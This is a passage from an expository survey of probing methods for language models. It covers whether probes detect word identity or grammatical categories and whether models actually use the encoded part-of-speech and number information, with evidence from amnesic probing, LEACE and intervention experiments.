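The overall average is 5. *Walk* is 1 above it and nouns are 2 above it, so the word and the class together predict 8 for *walk* as a noun. The actual value is 9, so the interaction is 1. If the interaction were zero everywhere, the network would make the same change to every word when it is used as a noun.

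In the real models, the word component was much larger than the class component or the interaction. In the last layer of Pythia 1.4B, the word component accounted for 18.8 per cent of the variation among the vectors for the noun and verb uses, the class component for 2.4 per cent and the interaction for 6.8 per cent. The other 72 per cent was variation between occurrences of the same word in the same class. At the input the interaction was close to zero, as expected, because the model looks up the same vector for *walk* in both uses.

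Houghton and colleagues then trained a separate linear probe for each word, to tell its noun uses from its verb uses. They used equal numbers of each, so recognising the word alone would give an accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing. They also removed the shared noun–verb direction, the difference between the average noun vector and the average verb vector across all the words. In the last layer, average accuracy on what remained was 0.94 for Pythia 1.4B and 0.90 for BabyLM 1.3B. For telling subject uses from object uses, it was 0.84 and 0.80. When they shuffled the labels within each word, all four scores were between 0.50 and 0.52.

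Neither the identity code nor the type-class code distinguishes one occurrence of *walk* from another, so these results rule out both codes for the words tested, which no random-label control can do.

Removing the shared direction makes the scores harder to interpret, though. If a network stored part of speech in the simplest way, by moving every noun use in one direction and every verb use in the other, the probe would have nothing left to detect and would score 0.50. So the 0.94 shows that the two uses of each word also differ in ways that vary from word to word. It doesn't measure how well Pythia encodes a general category of noun.

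Some of these differences may have little to do with grammar. The noun *bear* usually refers to an animal, while the verb means to carry or endure. A probe that works on one word at a time could learn to separate the two uses by meaning alone.

The class component, which the probe never receives, is the evidence for a general category. It made up 5 to 10 per cent of the structure that the three components describe for part of speech. (The paper's text gives 4 to 8 per cent, but its appendix shows that the text swaps the figures for part of speech and grammatical role.) The class component is small compared with the word component, but a part of speech is only one fact about a word, and a probe can read a small component if it is consistent.

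### *A walk* and *to walk*

None of these tests removes the neighbouring words. *Walk* is usually a noun after *a* and a verb after *to*, so a vector that recorded only the previous word would let a probe separate the two uses. A probe could separate subjects from objects in a similar way, since in English a subject usually comes before the verb and an object after it. Pythia and BabyLM process text from left to right, and the words on the left often indicate the part of speech or grammatical role.

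Kunz and Kuhlmann found that neighbouring words can be recovered even more accurately from BERT's vectors than from ELMo's. Their probe predicted surrounding words from a single BERT vector. Its accuracy was between 6 and 12 per cent at the input, and peaked at 62.3 per cent for the next word in layer 3 and 51.2 per cent for the previous word in layer 2. Accuracy for words two positions away peaked at 24.2 per cent in layer 6, and for words three positions away it reached 14.7 per cent.

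Any tagger has to use the neighbouring words to decide whether *walk* is a noun. The question is whether the network already stores the answer or the probe computes it.

Kunz and Kuhlmann reasoned that a probe should learn a stored answer quickly, so contextual vectors should have their largest advantage when the probe has few labelled examples. They tested this on dependency labels by comparing BERT's input layer with layer 6. The input layer did better with up to 1,024 examples, and layer 6 did better only with more. They suspect that a probe first learns simple clues, such as the word *the*, which are easiest to recognise at the input. This makes it less likely that layer 6 contains a ready-made answer, but doesn't rule it out, because a probe needs some examples to find even a neatly stored answer among hundreds of other numbers. For part of speech, Zhang and Bowman found that the trained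 network kept its advantage with 1 per cent of the labels.

Removing the shared noun–verb direction doesn't remove information about neighbouring words either. Suppose a vector contains only the previous word, and the text has *a walk* and *to walk* but *the run* and *they run*. The shared direction separates *a* and *the* from *to* and *they*. After it is removed, the vectors for *a* and *to* still differ, so a probe trained only on *walk* can separate its two uses perfectly. Real words also have their own typical neighbours, which could account for some of the interaction.

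Houghton and colleagues checked for this. In each layer, they trained a linear map $W$ to predict the vector at one position from the vector just before it:

$$h_t \approx W h_{t-1}$$

They trained $W$ without using the words under study as targets, then applied it to the vectors that came just before those words. They compared the resulting interaction, which the preceding text alone would produce, with the real one. In the last layer, the preceding text explained between 8 and 21 per cent of the interaction, depending on the model and the category. For part of speech, the share was 21 per cent in Pythia 1.4B and 11 per cent in BabyLM 1.3B. In earlier layers of the BabyLM models, it reached 44 per cent. A non-linear map changed these shares by at most 3 percentage points.

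They conclude that most of the interaction comes from how the network processes the word itself. This is fair for the average vectors, but it doesn't show how the probe reached 0.94. The share measures how much of the interaction the context accounts for, and a probe may need only a small part of the interaction. In the same layer, the class component is only 2.4 per cent of the variation, yet it is useful for telling nouns from verbs.

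The map is also the same for every word. If the network records *to* differently when the current word is *walk* than when it is *run*, a single map will miss much of this information, which will then be counted as coming from the word. A more direct check would be to train the same probe on the vector just before *walk*. If it also scored about 0.94 there, the preceding text would be enough to explain the result. A much lower score would show that the network had added something at *walk*.

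### Which toy code passes which test

The four toy codes make it easier to compare the tests. A fifth, the neighbour code, records nothing but the previous word.

The last column requires at least two ambiguous words, because with only one, the shared difference would be the whole difference. It is therefore based on the assumption that *dog* is sometimes a verb, and that *dog* and *walk* tend to follow different words.

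| Code | Unseen words | Invented words | One word in two uses | The same, without the shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity code | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Type-class code | passes, except on unusual uses | passes only if the form of the word shows its class | fails | fails |
| Contextual code | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Exception code | fails | fails | passes | passes |
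| Neighbour code | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The contextual code fails the last test because it consists only of the shared direction. The exception code passes because its mark means "noun" for *walk* and "verb" for *dog*, so there is no shared direction to remove. The neighbour code contains no grammatical categories, but it passes every test as long as the neighbours appeared in the probe's training data.

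A test that could detect the neighbour code would have to hold back the neighbouring words from training as well. A researcher could train the probe on nouns after *a* and *the* and on verbs after *to*, then test it on nouns after *my* and verbs after *they*. A probe trained on the neighbour code would perform at chance, because the code has a separate symbol for every word, while a probe trained on a network that had learned to group *my* with *a* could pass.

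## Whether encoded information must also be used by the model

A probe that separates noun uses of *walk* from verb uses shows that the difference is present in a network's vectors, but not that the rest of the network uses it. Some philosophers and researchers hold that a network encodes a property only if it uses that property in its own computation. To test for such use, a researcher has to change the vectors and see whether the network's output changes.

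### Three conditions for representing a property

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, begins with an imagined mistake. BERT has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects *John danced waltzes across the room*. A researcher suggests that BERT mistook *waltzes* for a verb. This can be true only if BERT represents parts of speech in a way that can be wrong and that affects its judgement. Harding therefore proposes three criteria:

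- Information: the network's vectors carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: a vector can be wrong about the property.

A successful probe meets only the first criterion. To meet the second, a researcher must reduce the information about the property, leave all other information alone, and find that the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues *the man with the children* with *is* 99 per cent of the time and *are* 1 per cent. If removing the subject's number changes this to 50–50, the model was using number. If the model switches to *was* instead, the change does not involve number. For the third criterion, the researcher would alter BERT's vector so that probes classify *waltzes* as a noun, then check whether BERT accepts the sentence.

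The case for requiring use is that information alone is too easy to find. If every sentence has unique vectors, as Pimentel and colleagues assumed, those vectors also carry information about whether the sentence has a prime number of letters, but nobody would say that BERT represents that. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on concepts of representation in philosophy, neuroscience and computing, similarly suggests that information one brain area formats for a hypothetical decoder may not count as a representation if no other part of the system receives it. A probe is such a decoder because a researcher adds it from outside the model.

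*Representation in large language models* gives conditions close to Harding's first two, but it rejects the third and objects to defining representation relative to a task.

Harding also gives control tasks a new purpose. A probe stands in for the way the rest of the network might read a vector, and control tasks exclude probes that memorise, on the assumption that the network doesn't read its vectors that way. This assumption is doubtful for a language model's last step, because the output layer has separate weights for each vocabulary item.

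### Properties that the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes can recover a property that was no help in a network's training. The networks learned natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The experiment on tense had three steps:

1. From 392,702 pairs of sentences, select the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense can't help to choose the answer because it never varies.
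2. Train one network on these pairs, and another on an equally large sample of the full collection, in which tense does vary.
3. Freeze both networks and train a probe with 200 hidden units to predict the tense of the main verb from a sentence's vector.

They did the same for the number of the subject and of the object. The words that carried the answer in the probe's training sentences didn't appear in its test sentences, so it couldn't rely on memorised word labels. The table gives probe accuracy (chance is 50 per cent) for three of their four kinds of network, first when the property varied in the network's training data and then when it was constant.

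| Network | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| LSTM, average of its states | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

Making the property useless for the task never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points, so a high score doesn't show that a network needed the property.

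The first network only adds up word vectors, yet it does about as well as the LSTMs. All the networks started with GloVe vectors, which had presumably already grouped past-tense verbs together. When Ravichander and colleagues started the summing network with random vectors and trained it on the full collection, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 83.7 to 60.1 per cent. Splitting the words between the probe's training and test sets therefore stops it from relying on a memorised list, but doesn't remove type-level information that the network inherited from GloVe.

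A simpler experiment avoids that problem. Networks learned to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. Half of the strings contained a *c* at a random position, but its presence had nothing to do with the answer. Probes still detected the *c* with accuracy well above chance, though the accuracy was lower in smaller networks.

The gap between what a probe detects and what the model uses also appears in newer models and for properties other than grammar. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for features in Gemma-2-2B that contributed to a toxicity probe's score but not to the model's next token. Removing these features cut the score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the model's top-ranked token. That token always changed when they removed the features that mattered only for the next token, while the probe's score barely moved. The separation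 was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the top-ranked token in 25 per cent of cases.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed Pythia models of six sizes through training. Probes could read the target variable after 1,000 steps, but pushing the vectors along the probe's direction had no clear effect on the models' answers in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. The models may still have used the variable by reading it along a different direction.

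### The case for stopping at readability

Ravichander and colleagues still recommend probes for finding out what a vector contains when someone plans to use it for another task. In that case, it doesn't matter whether the original network used the information. It also doesn't matter when a researcher wants to know what a network can learn from plain text.

It is also hard to show that a network doesn't use a feature. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) distinguishes features that affect only the next token from "pre-cached" features that affect later ones. A test that measured only effects on the next token would miss the second kind. If a property must be used to count as encoded, then whether it counts can depend on which outputs a researcher measured.

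It is reasonable to show only that a property can be read from a model's representations if the study claims nothing more. Showing that BERT relies on parts of speech to predict words requires an intervention.

### Removing parts of speech from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed part-of-speech information from BERT's last layer and measured how well BERT could still predict words. They first trained a linear classifier, with a table of weights $W$, to predict the tags. They then applied a projection $P$ that removes every direction the classifier uses, so that for any vector $h$

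$$WPh = 0$$

They trained a new classifier on the altered vectors, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no classifier did more than one point better than always guessing the most common tag.

Any damage to the vectors could make predictions worse, so one control removed the same number of directions, chosen at random. A second control supplied the true tag as an extra input and retrained the output layer, to see whether the tag alone could make up for the loss.

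BERT learns by predicting hidden words, but researchers usually probe it with the words visible, so Elazar and colleagues tested both conditions. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly.

| Input and tagset | Directions removed | Unaltered BERT | Random removal | Tag removal | Tag supplied again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word visible, 45 tags | 585 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
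| Word visible, 12 tags | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Word hidden, 45 tags | 675 | 57.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 | 59.5 |
| Word hidden, 12 tags | 240 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 | 66.5 |

The results for 12 tags are the most convincing, because random removal did little harm there. With 45 tags, the procedure removed most of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors, and even random removal caused a drop of more than 30 points.

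Phrase boundaries gave the opposite result. A probe could tell with 85.1 per cent accuracy whether a visible word began a phrase, compared with 59.3 for guessing, but removing this information slightly raised word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer but not in the last. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing a property affected word prediction, though six properties are too few to show much.

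### Did the removal delete the word as well?

A direction that helps to predict a word's tag may also help to identify the word. If so, amnesic probing has the same confound as ordinary probing. The toy identity code is an extreme case, because a network can use it to identify each of the four words every time.

If we remove directions until no linear classifier can tag better than 58 per cent, the score for always answering "noun", the removal must give different words the same vector. Either all four words merge, or *dog* merges with *eat* and *tree* merges with *walk*. A classifier that can still separate *eat* from the other words can score 88 per cent by labelling it a verb and everything else a noun. Separating only *tree* or only *walk* allows a score of 62 per cent.

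The network can then identify at most 50 per cent of the words. In the milder case, supplying the true tag raises this to 92 per cent, because the tag separates *dog* from *eat* and usually separates *tree* from *walk*. So accuracy with the identity code falls a lot and recovers well when the tag is supplied, as it did with BERT, even though the code contains only the word's identity.

Hiding the word doesn't solve the problem, because the vector must then hold BERT's prediction of the word, and the predicted word largely determines the tag. Recovery is also harder to interpret when the word is hidden, because the true tag gives BERT information that it may not have been able to infer. This is probably why accuracy with 12 tags rose above its original level.

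The losses were largest where the tag narrows down the word most. With 12 tags and the words hidden, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 16.6 per cent for determiners and from 78.0 to 4.3 for conjunctions, but only from 42.9 to 34.3 for nouns and from 46.7 to 35.0 for verbs. English has few determiners, so removing the information that a word is a determiner from its vector removes much of what identifies *the*.

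Elazar and colleagues also applied their method to Hewitt and Liang's random labels, a control that removes information about word identity. BERT's accuracy fell faster than after removing random directions, but more slowly than after removing the directions for the real tags. This suggests that the tag directions matter more than directions for arbitrary groupings of words, though it can't show whether they depend on the sentence. Elazar and colleagues consider the control unsuitable because identifying words is the core of BERT's task.

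### More precise removal

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reports that the original amnesic probing method failed its control. With visible words and 45 tags, removing the 765 directions the method selected left BERT with 14.6 per cent accuracy, while removing 765 random directions left it with only 4.9 per cent.

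Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per tag, the difference between the average vector for that tag and the average for all the others. LEACE removes all linear information about the tags while changing the vectors as little as it can. With 45 tags, accuracy fell from 94.1 to 65.4 per cent with mean projection and to 71.0 with LEACE, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than half a point. With 12 tags, accuracy fell only to 86.9 per cent with mean projection and 90.2 with LEACE.

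This is better evidence of use, because the loss can't come from general damage. But the loss was again concentrated in function words. Mean projection and LEACE both lowered accuracy on determiners by 67.6 points and had no effect on verbs. Accuracy on nouns fell 5.1 points with mean projection and rose 0.9 with LEACE. The percentages suggest a small sample, perhaps 34 determiners and 117 nouns. The experiment gives little evidence that BERT's last layer uses a general category of noun or verb to name words.

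The layer where a model uses a property most can also differ from the layer where a probe predicts it best. *LEACE* (2023) found that removing part-of-speech information from BERT had the largest effect at layer 11, whereas linear probes predicted parts of speech best from earlier layers.

### Plural nouns in newer models

Changing a property is more informative than removing it, because the change should produce a particular new output. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) did this for verb agreement. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, did it with individual features. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M and gave the model prompts such as *the men in the park*. Removing the plural features from the subject noun made the model produce singular verbs,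 such as *is* instead of *are*, and the opposite change produced plural verbs. They found similar results in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

This comes close to what Harding asks for, since the output changes just as it should when number changes. Singular features had less effect than plural ones, which suggests that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. Pythia-70M also has features that mark plural nouns but don't affect the verb. So even when the model uses a property, some of the information a probe could read may play no part in agreement.

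The intervention doesn't rule out word identity, though, because *man* and *men* are different word types, and a model could get the number from a stored fact about each. Nouns like *sheep*, which have the same form in the singular and plural, would be a stricter test. If changing the number features on *sheep* in *two sheep* also changed the verb, the model would be using number information it had derived from the sentence.

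### Why one test can't replace the other

Two toy networks show that ruling out word lookup and showing that a network uses a code are separate tests. In the first, the output layer reads a code for the word's identity and names the word. Changing the code changes the output, so the network uses it, but a probe that predicts tags from this code is only looking up words. The second network has a contextual code that no later layer reads. A probe can use this code to distinguish the noun *walk* from the verb perfectly, which rules out lookup, but erasing the code doesn't change the output.

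Real experiments also tend either to rule out word-identity lookup or to show that the model uses the encoded information, but not both. Houghton and colleagues' within-word probes rule out lookup in Pythia, but they don't show that its predictions depend on the difference between a word's two uses. Solinsky and Pakhomov's interventions show that models in the same family use the information, without ruling out lookup.
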